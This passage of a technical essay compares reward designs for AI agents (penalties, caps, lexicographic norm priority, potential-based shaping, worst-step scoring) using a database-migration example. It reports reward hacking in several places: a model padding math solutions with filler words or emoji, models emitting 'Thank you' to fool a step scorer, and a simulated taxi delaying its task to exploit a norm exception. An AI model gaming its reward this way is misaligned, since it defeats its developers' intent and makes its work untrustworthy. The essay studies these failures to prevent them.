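Suppose the database agent can decline the job, follow the careful routine (3 points, 2% losses) or follow a more elaborate routine that earns 5 points for its steps but loses data 6% of the time. Each loss counts as 1, and the cap is 2%. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent chooses the elaborate routine, whose loss rate exceeds the cap by 0.04, so with $\eta = 100$ each update adds 4 to $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 50$ both routines are worth 2 points. After 13 updates $\lambda$ is 52, the agent switches to the careful routine, and $\lambda$ stops rising because the loss rate now equals the cap.

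So the method still uses a weighted sum during training, but the developer sets an acceptable risk and training finds the weight. An owner can probably judge a 2% risk more easily than a penalty of 52 points. But once losses are under the cap, $\lambda$ can fall to zero, and the agent has no reason to reduce them further. With a cap of 1%, the best policy is to do the careful migration half the time and decline it the other half, at random, which few owners would want. Dividing scores by their spread within a group can also weaken the effect of a rising $\lambda$, just as it can cancel the size of a fixed penalty.

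### Choosing on harm first

In lexicographic selection, the agent learns two estimates of what will follow from each action in each situation: $Q_V$, the expected violations, counted as negative numbers, and $Q_R$, the expected reward. It keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$ and picks the one among them with the highest $Q_R$. This requires no cap on violations and no weight for trading violations against reward.

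Alcaraz illustrates this with a self-driving taxi about to pick up a customer in a city. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking space nearby.

| Action | Expected reward $Q_R$ | Expected violations $Q_V$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

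The first stage rules out stopping and speeding, and the taxi then chooses 50 km/h over 30. If each violation instead subtracted 30 points from the reward, stopping on the road would score highest, with 70 points. A penalty above 40 points would prevent this, but no fixed penalty would be enough if the reward for stopping could grow without limit. Alcaraz objects to penalties for this reason and compares the case to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite prize outweighs any finite loss.

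Strict selection uses credit only to break ties on harm, and learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so credit rarely matters in practice. If an agent estimates two equally good actions at 0.999 and 0.998, it will discard one of them because of an error in the third decimal place. Rare harms make this worse, because telling a 2% loss rate from a 2.5% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 14,000 runs of each policy.

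Alcaraz therefore proposes a tolerant version, which keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within a margin $\delta$ of the best. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, −0.2 and −1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Under the strict rule, the agent picks the action with reward 10. A margin of 0.3 also admits the action with reward 15, but not the one with reward 20. In the database example, a margin of 0.05 would admit both declining and the careful migration, and the agent would then choose the migration because it earns more credit. But harm carries no weight within the margin, so a routine with 5% losses and 3.1 points of credit would beat the careful routine.

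Alcaraz tested both versions on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost points for the time it took, and the norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. In the basic task, the taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77, where the best possible score without a violation was 79. Another task had a shortcut across one pavement tile. The strict agent avoided it, while an agent with a margin of 1 took it and earned more but committed one violation. The agent applies the margin separately at every step, so a margin of 1 would not stop it from taking a second shortcut later. The tests show that giving harm priority can work in this setting, but not that a weighted sum would have failed, because Alcaraz did not include an agent trained on one.

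One result shows a limit of any rule that counts violations. In a version where the taxi was not penalized for waiting without a passenger, it learned to wait until evening before collecting its customer, because an exception allowed it to speed at that time. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The taxi committed no violation, so giving violations priority could not discourage this behavior.

### Learning a norm and obeying a filter

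In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trained agents with one reward for the task and a separate penalty for breaking norms. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from formal rules, checks each action against the norms. If it can prove that the action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty $p$. Otherwise it receives 0.

When the agent ranks policies by violations alone, the size of $p$ makes no difference. If $V_p$ is a policy's expected total penalty at size $p$ and $V_q$ is its expected total at size $q$, then

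$$V_p = \frac{p}{q}\,V_q$$

for every policy. Changing the penalty multiplies all the totals by the same positive number, so the policy with the fewest expected violations stays the best. In a weighted sum, by contrast, the size of the penalty determines how much risk the agent accepts.

Neufeld tested the idea on a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets while avoiding a ghost. A special pellet lets the player eat the ghost for 200 extra points, but doing so breached the norms, which required Pac-Man to be benevolent. One agent used lexicographic selection and another used a suitably weighted sum. Neufeld also tried a filter that removes forbidden actions while the agent plays.

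| Agent | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on game reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained with norms (either method) | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained on game reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with norms (either method) | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the priority rule produced the same policy, so they share a row. Neither eliminated the violations, even in a game this small, which is a reason to keep a filter in place after training. The filter alone also did badly, because an agent that has never learned the norms plans as if it could eat the ghost, and the filter blocks it at the last moment.

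*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a related failure in a constrained process where the constraint is an obligation written in logic. Training can improve both the reward and the probability of meeting the obligation. But when the updates optimized only reward and a filter blocked the forbidden states, the agent never learned to avoid those states, and its probability of meeting the obligation did not increase.

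### From a ranking of norms to a set of penalties

A restraining bolt is an add-on to an agent's reward. It contains a list of rules written in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "before sunset". It originally gave the agent a bonus whenever its behaviour satisfied a rule.

Giving an agent bonuses for following rules goes wrong when the rules are conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A vehicle logically satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so the agent collects bonuses for driving around empty streets and may put off finishing its task. In some environments, no choice of bonus avoids this without making the agent ignore the rule. Normative restraining bolts therefore penalise violations instead.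 Process credit could create the same problem. A database agent that earned a point for every minute it kept the data safe would have a reason never to finish the migration.

Researchers originally set the penalties in these bolts by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) showed how to compute them from a ranking of the norms. The target is a policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm. If several policies tie, the next norm decides between them, and so on down the ranking, with the agent's own task last. Such a policy always exists, even when the norms conflict. The method then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one, much as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computed the smallest ethical weight in the civility game.

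The test case is a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The top norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the lower one is to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. When avoiding danger was the only norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, another case of the inaction trap. When both norms applied in ranked order, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which was unavoidable, and then went around a second one even though crossing it would have brought more resources.

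The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already earned a reward for selling goods at the market and needed less of a penalty to go there. A developer who gave larger penalties to more important norms could therefore easily set the wrong penalties. However, even for these two norms in one small grid, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

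### The robot on the bridge

Avoiding harm can also conflict with a duty to help. Dargasz describes a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into people on the bridge, they may fall into the river, where they will drown unless it rescues them. One natural moral reward is −1 for pushing a person into the water, +1 when the robot has rescued everyone, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone is drowning and another person blocks the way. The robot scores 0 if it stands still while the first person drowns, and it gets the same score (−1 + 1 = 0, ignoring discounting) if it pushes the second person in and then rescues both.

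Two separate scores would distinguish these runs, since the first has one push and one completed rescue and the second has neither. But a rule that prioritizes avoiding pushes over completing rescues would make the robot stand still, and many people would disagree with that choice. Keeping the scores apart doesn't settle which one should have priority, or whether failing to help should count as harm.

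Dargasz's reason-based agent works from facts and ranked reasons, using Horty's default logic. A person on the bridge is a reason for an obligation not to push anyone in, and a drowning person is a reason for an obligation to attempt a rescue. If the robot can meet both obligations, for example by waiting for the person on the bridge to move, it has to do so. If it can't, it acts on the higher-ranked reason. A moral judge, such as a group of people affected by the system, teaches the robot both the reasons and their order by correcting it case by case. If the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that the drowning was a reason for a rescue, and the robot adds that reason to its theory.

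The obligation not to push anyone is a constraint, so a filter can enforce it by blocking certain moves. The obligation to rescue someone is a task, so the robot interrupts its delivery and switches to a separate network trained for rescues. The ranking can put either obligation first. Dargasz thinks that morality may sometimes require the robot to risk pushing one person to save another, and concludes that safety constraints alone can't capture ethical behaviour.

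A fixed order improves on the −1 and +1 rewards because someone has chosen it openly and can correct it. However, it leaves out probabilities. A rule that always puts rescue first treats a 1% risk of a push the same as a 90% risk. Dargasz points out that people's intuitions about the case depend on how likely the push is, how badly it would hurt the person, and whether waiting would still leave time for a rescue.

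### Tiny risks

The most common objection to strict priority is that a tiny risk of harm can outweigh any benefit. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest-priority norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so the car never leaves the garage. The database agent would never migrate anything either, because every migration carries some risk.

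Their answer is to weaken the order. They train many policies with different penalties and pick the one with the highest value of

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average return}}{\text{highest possible return}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the agent never violates norm $i$ and falls towards 0 as violations increase, and $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. With $b = 10$, each rank counts ten times as much as the one below it. A very large $b$ approaches strict priority, and $b = 1$ treats all the norms alike.

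They tried this in a larger Pac-Man game with conflicting norms. The more important norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and the less important one allowed it to eat only blue ghosts. As $b$ increased, the selected policies broke the more important norm only slightly less often but broke the less important one far more often. That supports the objection to strictness, at least in this game. The search also takes a lot of computation, since it trained five policies for each of 100 combinations of penalties for every set of norms. The longest training runs took about five hours per policy, so a search with runs of that length takes about 2,500 hours of processor time.

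A defender of strict priority can also count the harms of doing nothing. If the old server has a 5% chance of failing and losing the same data, strict priority favours the careful migration, which has a 2% chance of losing it. Likewise, keeping the car in the garage may leave a patient without a lift to hospital. But this helps only when inaction is dangerous. If a migration would only save the owner money, strict priority would still rule it out because of a small risk of data loss.

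### Dilemmas and duties to act

A ban on all harm can also leave the agent with no permitted policy. In that case, $\lambda$ would rise forever in a constrained process with a cap of zero, because every available policy exceeds the cap. Lexicographic selection avoids this problem by minimizing violations instead of requiring none.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) builds this into a rule about which actions an agent may take. The paper develops AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care about people as a mother cares about her child. In its simulated world, people ask for water and the agent has two steps to serve each request, but it can earn more by doing its own task. Each action has an acceptability score between 0 and 1, based on the worst harm the agent could not rule out after taking it. Letting a request lapse scores 0.2, and giving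 someone poisoned water scores 0. The agent may take only actions that score at least 0.5. If no action scores that high, it may take those with the highest score.

Suppose the water is poisoned. With one step left, the agent can either poison the person or let the request lapse, so the rule permits only a lapse. With two steps left, it can replace the water now and serve it on the next step, so the rule permits only that. Doing its own task instead would harm nobody immediately, but it would leave too little time to help safely. An agent that judged only immediate consequences would do its own task and cause an avoidable lapse.

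Choosing the least bad option also requires a scale that distinguishes between bad options. Neufeld's norm-guided agents of 2022 sometimes lacked such a scale. After an agent violates one norm, a second norm may specify how to limit the damage, but the theorem prover gave the same penalty whether or not the agent followed the second norm.

Balogh's lapses also address the objection that duties to do good fit badly as constraints. A filter can enforce a prohibition by blocking the action that would break it, but no single step breaks a duty to rescue someone, because the agent can always start on the next step until it is too late. A deadline solves this by fixing the moment when failure becomes a violation. The merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset has such a deadline, and so could a duty to make a backup before the migration begins. The backup would then be a requirement and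 no longer earn process credit. Open-ended aims, such as keeping the owner well informed, have no natural deadline and fit better as credit.

### When a large penalty gives the same policy

Balogh also works out when an ordinary penalty does the same job as priority. Suppose that the agent's own value for each action can be anything from $-M$ to $M$, independently of the others, and that every forbidden action has a fixed penalty $c$. In the worst case, a permitted action is worth $-M$ and a forbidden one is worth $M - c$. The agent is therefore certain to choose a permitted action exactly when

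$$M - c < -M, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > 2M$$

At $c = 2M$ the two can tie. $2M$ is the width of the credit range, so if credit runs from 0 to 3 points, the penalty for a certain harm must be more than 3. When the penalty is large enough, the agent chooses exactly as it would under strict priority, including among the permitted actions.

If the agent's values have no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough, which confirms Alcaraz's argument. In Balogh's world, serving a request earns 3 points, so with a penalty of $c$ the agent prefers its own task once that task is worth more than $3 + c$ points. A penalty of 10 fails above 13 points, and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. Multiplying the value of a forbidden action by a fixed positive factor also fails. The agent can avoid the need for an infinite penalty by squeezing all its values into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their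 order, and then adding 1 to those of permitted actions. Every forbidden action then scores below 1, however high its original value, and every permitted action scores above 1.

The condition $c > 2M$ assumes that a forbidden action always incurs the full penalty. When harm is only a risk, the break-even rule for weighted sums applies, so the penalty must exceed the credit at stake divided by the extra risk. The careful migration offers 3 points at a 2% risk, so a weighted sum matches strict priority only if the penalty exceeds 3/0.02 = 150. For the same credit at a risk of one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 3 million. The theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues implies that some penalty is always large enough in a finite environment with a fixed set of risks. If the extra risk can be arbitrarily small, no penalty is large enough, even when credit is bounded.

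A penalty above 150 also has the drawback of strict priority, because the agent declines every migration. The owner has to decide how much risk to accept, and can express that decision with a sum, a cap or a tolerance margin. These methods can still differ in training. Balogh notes that two rules with the same best actions may have different gradients, which determine how each update changes the policy. A penalty of 3 million would dwarf every difference in credit or destabilise the updates, whereas an agent that estimates harm and credit separately can learn both on ordinary scales.

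Separate estimates help only if credit doesn't affect the estimate of harm. Balogh shows this with a source that reports every outcome as fine. If that source supplies a share $f$ of the training signal, the learned acceptability of a lapse rises from 0.2 to $0.2(1-f) + f$, which reaches the 0.5 threshold at $f = 0.375$. For poisoning, the threshold is reached at $f = 0.5$. Trained networks crossed the threshold within 0.003 of these values. In a language-model agent, one network would probably produce both estimates, so rewarding it for careful-looking work could also change its estimate of harm.

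## Whether credit from many steps can offset one harm

Critics of the weighted sum often complain that an agent can offset a harm with credit for good conduct. A large penalty prevents this only if credit stays within a known range, and credit earned at each step may add up without limit. Whether the complaint holds depends on how much credit the agent could have earned without causing the harm.

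### When credit changes the choice

Suppose an agent has taken fourteen credited steps towards moving the database, worth one point each, and must now choose between two commands. One finishes the move safely, and the other loses the data and incurs a 10-point penalty. The run ends with 14 points in the first case and 4 in the second. Both totals include the same credit, so the penalty counts in full against the harmful command. The run that destroys the customer records still has a positive score, but that doesn't favour the harmful command, because the agent would score 10 points more by choosing the safe one.

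Credit for steps changes the agent's best choice only when the agent can't earn that credit without causing the harm. Suppose the new server has a faulty disk, so every migration will lose the data, and an agent that accepts the job has to finish it. Declining scores 0. Accepting earns 14 for the fourteen steps and loses 10 for the data loss, for a total of 4, so under the plain sum the best policy is to accept a job that is certain to lose the data.

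If $C_h$ is the most credit available with the harm, $C_0$ is the most available without it, and $L$ is the penalty, the harm pays when

$$C_h - C_0 > L$$

If the agent could earn 9 of the 14 points on a harmless job instead, the migration would bring only 5 extra points and a 10-point penalty, so the agent would refuse it.

One solution is to let an agent that stops early keep its credit. With the faulty disk, it would then take the fourteen steps, stop before the final command and score 14. But without a reward for finishing, it would also stop before a safe migration, because going ahead could only lower its score. A reward of 1 point for finishing fixes this. Going ahead then adds 0.8 points on average when the risk of loss is 2%, but subtracts 9 when loss is certain. The agent still has to recognise the danger before it issues the command.

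Training can also go wrong when credit and harm are separable, because a GRPO group may not contain the best available alternative. Suppose seven short, harmless runs earn 3 points each, and an eighth run takes fourteen credited steps but loses the data and scores 4. Its group-relative advantage is about +2.6, so the update makes its actions more likely. A harmless run with fourteen credited steps would have scored 14, but the group doesn't contain one.

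### Why credit grows with length

A run's return depends on how often each rewarded step occurs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times, after discounting, that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Without discounting, ten steps worth 1 point each weigh as much as one event worth 10.

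Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns 1 point per room. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 points to 1, but the owner would prefer the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the robot's reward would never reverse the owner's ranking. They also prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, two reward functions can avoid such reversals only if one of them gives every policy the same value. A developer therefore can't expect to remove every reversal by choosing the credits more carefully.

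The penalty for one harm is fixed, but the agent influences how many steps it takes. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* uses a weighted sum with a process reward at every step. Over 2,000 actions, even 0.01 points per action would add up to 20 points, twice the penalty for losing the database. The M2 reward also includes a term for finishing quickly relative to a baseline, which discourages extra steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to pad its solutions to mathematics problems for more reward. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned up to 1 from a process reward model, a second model that judges reasoning steps. In one solution, the trained model began with sensible steps that scored above 0.9, then kept adding steps that contained a single word, such as "nothing",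 or an emoji. Those scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the solution's return reached 146.42. After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.2% of the test problems, down from 24.9% before training. The same model rewarded only for correct answers solved 30.6%.

But longer runs aren't always padded. *TRACE* (2026) rewards search agents for the final answer and also gives credit for steps that make the right answer more predictable to a reference model. Early in training, its runs lengthened faster than runs with the outcome reward alone, and a larger model trained this way was more accurate after 160 training steps than the comparison model was after 200. In *SWE-MILE* (2026), which credits coding agents for reaching milestones, runs grew more slowly than with an outcome reward. So a developer who sees runs getting longer still has to check what the extra steps do.

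Discounting limits the total credit only loosely. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an endless series of one-point steps is worth 20 points. Discounting also shrinks a harm that comes late. In the faulty-disk example, the fourteen steps are worth about 10.2 points at the start, but the penalty on the next step is worth only 4.9, so accepting the job scores about 5.4 instead of the undiscounted 4. *ProCredit* (2026) describes discounting as a tax on length, since each extra turn lowers the value of earlier turns by 5% of the rewards still to come. This deters idle turns, but an extra turn that earns a point still raises the total whenever the rewards still to come are worth less than 20 points.

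### The bicycle that went in circles

Researchers met this problem long before they trained language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a distant goal, adding rewards along the way, a technique called shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the later solution). On each lap, the agent earned credit for riding towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

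Klassen reproduces the problem with an agent that moves along a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

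Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen explains, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. Their solution assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can represent how much progress the agent has made. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

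In Klassen's row, the potential rises by 3 with each position. The agent gains 3 extra points for moving forward and loses 3 for moving back, so going forward and back lowers its total by 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

The same cancellation happens over a whole run. If the run visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

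Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the final situation has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every run from that starting point. The extra reward therefore can't change which policy is best, however long the agent's route. Klassen also shows that the extra reward lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same and policies that were nearly best remain so.

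Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Guidance without extra value

In the database example, the potential could be the number of precautions in place. The agent would gain a point for making a backup and lose it if it deleted the backup. At the end of the run, it would lose whatever potential remained. Without discounting, accepting the job with the faulty disk would then score 14 − 14 − 10 = −10, so the agent would decline.

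This also stops credit for precautions from making the agent accept more risk. With 1 point for finishing, the break-even risk stays at 10% however many precautions the developer credits. The careful policy still scores higher than the careless one, but only because it loses data less often, so someone who thinks the owner is entitled to careful work whatever the result can't express that view through shaping alone.

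Shaping can still help the agent learn sooner. If the potential of each situation equalled the return that the best policy would collect from there, the immediate reward for an action would reflect its long-term effect. Developers have to guess that return, and the gain may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot, reports that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally. They were much less sensitive to their weight than the other kinds, which is useful when nobody knows the right weight.

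The deduction at the end is easy to leave out. Without it, a run that ends with three precautions in place keeps 3 points, and the credit again has value of its own. Even then, if rewards aren't discounted, the agent can't gain more from this credit than the difference between the highest potential and the starting potential.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a related rule that credits a search agent only when its progress reaches a new maximum. The agent isn't penalized for losing progress, but it earns nothing for regaining it. Under this rule, an agent riding a bicycle toward a goal could not earn points on every lap by riding in circles, but it would keep the credit for its closest approach to the goal.

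### Scoring a run by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum. A process reward model gives step $t$ of an answer the score $r_t$, and $w$ is the step with the lowest score. The return from step $t$ on is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The value of the whole answer is the score of its worst step. Steps before it get the same score because they led to it, and steps after it get 0. Adding a good step can't raise the return because it doesn't change the minimum score.

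Training programs normally add rewards, so Cheng and colleagues keep the addition and change the scores beforehand:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

This gives most of the weight to the lowest score. At $T = 0.1$, the value they used, scores of 1, 1 and −1 become almost exactly 0, 0 and −1.

In one of their training examples, the model wrote three planning steps, which scored well, and then six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Training on the sum of the step scores made the planning steps much more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, so the model could improve its score by planning and never calculating. Training on the minimum score made every step less likely, with the largest drop for the first wrong step.

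With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when the researchers added rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | Average on five benchmarks |
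| --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.5 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Worst step only | 49.3 |
| Worst step, plus correct answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The stability is more convincing than the lead of the model in the last row. That model beat the one trained only on correct answers by 5 points on average, but 4.5 of those points came from a single benchmark, where it scored 82.5 against 60.0.

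Taking the minimum also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In runs that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer gave these replies high scores because its input did not show whether more steps would follow. Rewards for correct answers prevented this in the run with the best results. When the researchers doubled the step scores, training collapsed at step 365 even with those rewards, after long, repetitive answers began to pass as correct.

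### Newer tests of the minimum

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared rewards based on the minimum step score with rewards based on the average. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions without the correct answers, using only a medical process reward model. With the minimum, accuracy on one question set rose 8.5 percentage points over the original model's. With the average, accuracy fell 0.9 points, even though the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, its maximum. The model could raise its average by adding easy steps around a flawed one. The minimum reward levelled off below the maximum, at about 0.73 to 0.75.

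Fan and colleagues had to add a rule that a response with no recognisable final choice scores 0, because the step scorer doesn't check whether the reasoning ends in an answer. Training on the worst step also worked less well for their smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. It gave an average accuracy of 61.4%, while using the same scorer to pick the best of 16 attempts by the model without this training gave 63.3%. Apparently, rewarding a model for improving its weakest step can help only if the model is already able to improve it.

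*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses the minimum, but with a different scorer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 4 points higher on three benchmarks than one trained on correct answers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the same principle when training the scorer itself. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, attributes the advantage to protection against "safe" intermediate steps that raise the sum without helping to solve the problem.

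All of these experiments concern reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin an answer. The steps in an agent's work often depend less on one another. In the database example, the careful agent could make a clumsy backup and then a better one, but the minimum would score the whole run by the clumsy backup. It would also give no extra credit for a second useful precaution. A skipped precaution isn't a step, so the scorer would have to mark down the later command that made the precaution necessary.

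Scoring a run by its lowest-scoring step does prevent additional good steps from offsetting a harm. If the step that loses the data scores −10, the run scores −10 whether it follows fourteen good steps or none. A second loss of the same size would not lower the score further, which is also true of some gates. The agent still trades credit against risk across runs. If every other step scores 1 and declining scores 0, going ahead has the higher expected score whenever the risk of loss is below 1/11, or about 9%.

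### Caps and averages

A cap is simpler. If a run can earn at most 3 points of process credit, the migration with the faulty disk scores 3 − 10 = −7, and the agent declines it, however many steps it could add. A cap below the penalty deters the agent from actions that are sure to cause harm, but not from all those that might. In this example, the agent still gains on average when the risk of harm is below 30%. Once the agent reaches the cap, further precautions earn nothing, even if they would be more useful than those it has already taken.

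Gao and colleagues tested a stricter cap, applied to each step. They choose a threshold $\eta$ and replace a step's score $r_k$ with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Under the first method, good steps score 0 and poor ones lose points, so padding can't raise the total. This rule alone would favour writing as little as possible, so the model also needs a reward for solving the problem. The second method subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The intermediate scores cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, and only the first step's score remains in the total.

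The small model solved 30.3% of the test problems with the cap, 30.7% with the subtraction, and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when trained on correct answers alone. The methods prevented the collapse, but even with both, process credit added less than one percentage point.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) limits credit by fixing in advance what can earn it. Its agent types commands into a computer terminal and receives 1/20 of a point for each automatic check that its finished work passes. These checks measure results rather than care, but adding up their partial credit poses the same problem. Each check counts only once, and no task has more than about 35 checks, so total credit can't exceed about 1.75 points.

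Yang and colleagues decided against rewarding the share of checks passed, because passing 10 out of 20 on a hard task would then earn the same as passing 2 out of 4 on an easy one. They reward the number passed instead, which gives 0.5 and 0.1 for those two runs. That makes sense as a measure of work done, but if they added a penalty of 0.5 points per harm, a run on a task with four checks could never offset one harm, while a run on the largest tasks could offset three.

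Even this bounded credit gave the agent a reason to prolong its runs. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control. A 122-billion-parameter model didn't show the same growth, even without a length penalty, and training raised its success rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks from 49.4% to 64.0%. Adding up credit can therefore work well when the agent can't create new things to be credited for.

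Averaging stops many credits from offsetting one harm only if the developer subtracts the penalty separately. If the developer averages all fifteen scores in the faulty-disk run, including the −10, the run scores 4/15, or about 0.27. That is still higher than the score for declining, because dividing a positive total by the number of steps never makes it negative. If the developer averages only the fourteen credits and then subtracts the full penalty, the run scores 1 − 10 = −9.

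Averaging can also reward padding, as the medical experiment showed. Gao and colleagues built artificial solutions by repeating parts of correct ones, and found that dividing by length or applying a fixed penalty for each step could still favour the repetitive versions over the originals.

| Rule | Score for fourteen credited steps and a certain loss | Can extra good steps raise the score? | Does care count for its own sake? |
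| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 4 | Yes, without limit | Yes |
| Credit capped at 3 points | −7 | Only up to the cap | Yes, up to the cap |
| Average of credit and penalty together | 0.27 | Yes, by diluting bad steps | Yes |
| Average credit, full penalty | −9 | Yes, but credit never exceeds 1 | Yes |
| Worst step | −10 | No | Only by avoiding a worse step |
| Potential-based shaping | −10 | No | No |

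A gate that cancels credit after a loss also gives −10. Declining the job scores 0 under every rule, so taking it scores higher only under the plain sum and the average that includes the penalty.

The choice among the other rules depends on why the developer gives credit. If precautions matter only because they prevent losses, potential-based shaping can guide the agent towards them without changing how much risk it should accept. If careful work is also valuable in itself, shaping would remove that value, while a cap on credit would keep some of it. The cap is safest when the agent can earn each credit only once. Otherwise, the agent could reach the cap by repeating one backup, without taking any other precaution.

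## Whether an agent should be penalised for bad luck

A cap on process credit limits how much good work can make up for a harm, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that worked well should be penalised at all when the harm happened by chance. Suppose two runs of the database migration take the same three precautions. In one, the new server works. In the other, it fails in a way the agent could not have detected, and the data is lost. Under the plain sum, the runs score 3 and −7. The whole difference comes from resultant luck, which is luck in how an action turns out.

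Philosophers disagree about whether a person can deserve more blame because of bad luck. In training, a penalty's effect on the agent's later behaviour also matters, so a penalty that would be unfair to a person could still train an agent well.

### Why results seem to matter

The dispute begins with the Control Principle, the idea that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control (*Moral Luck*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). If so, two people who differ only through luck should get the same assessment.

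Everyday judgements of blame often depend on luck. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he never has to brake hard, he will blame himself only for slight negligence. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the child's death, although he was equally negligent in both cases and couldn't control whether a child ran out. Criminal law similarly punishes attempted murder less severely than murder, even if the victim survived only because of a bullet-proof vest.

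Nagel argues that the outcome's effect on blame isn't due to the emotions of the moment, because people can say in advance what the verdict would be for each outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing back upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't.

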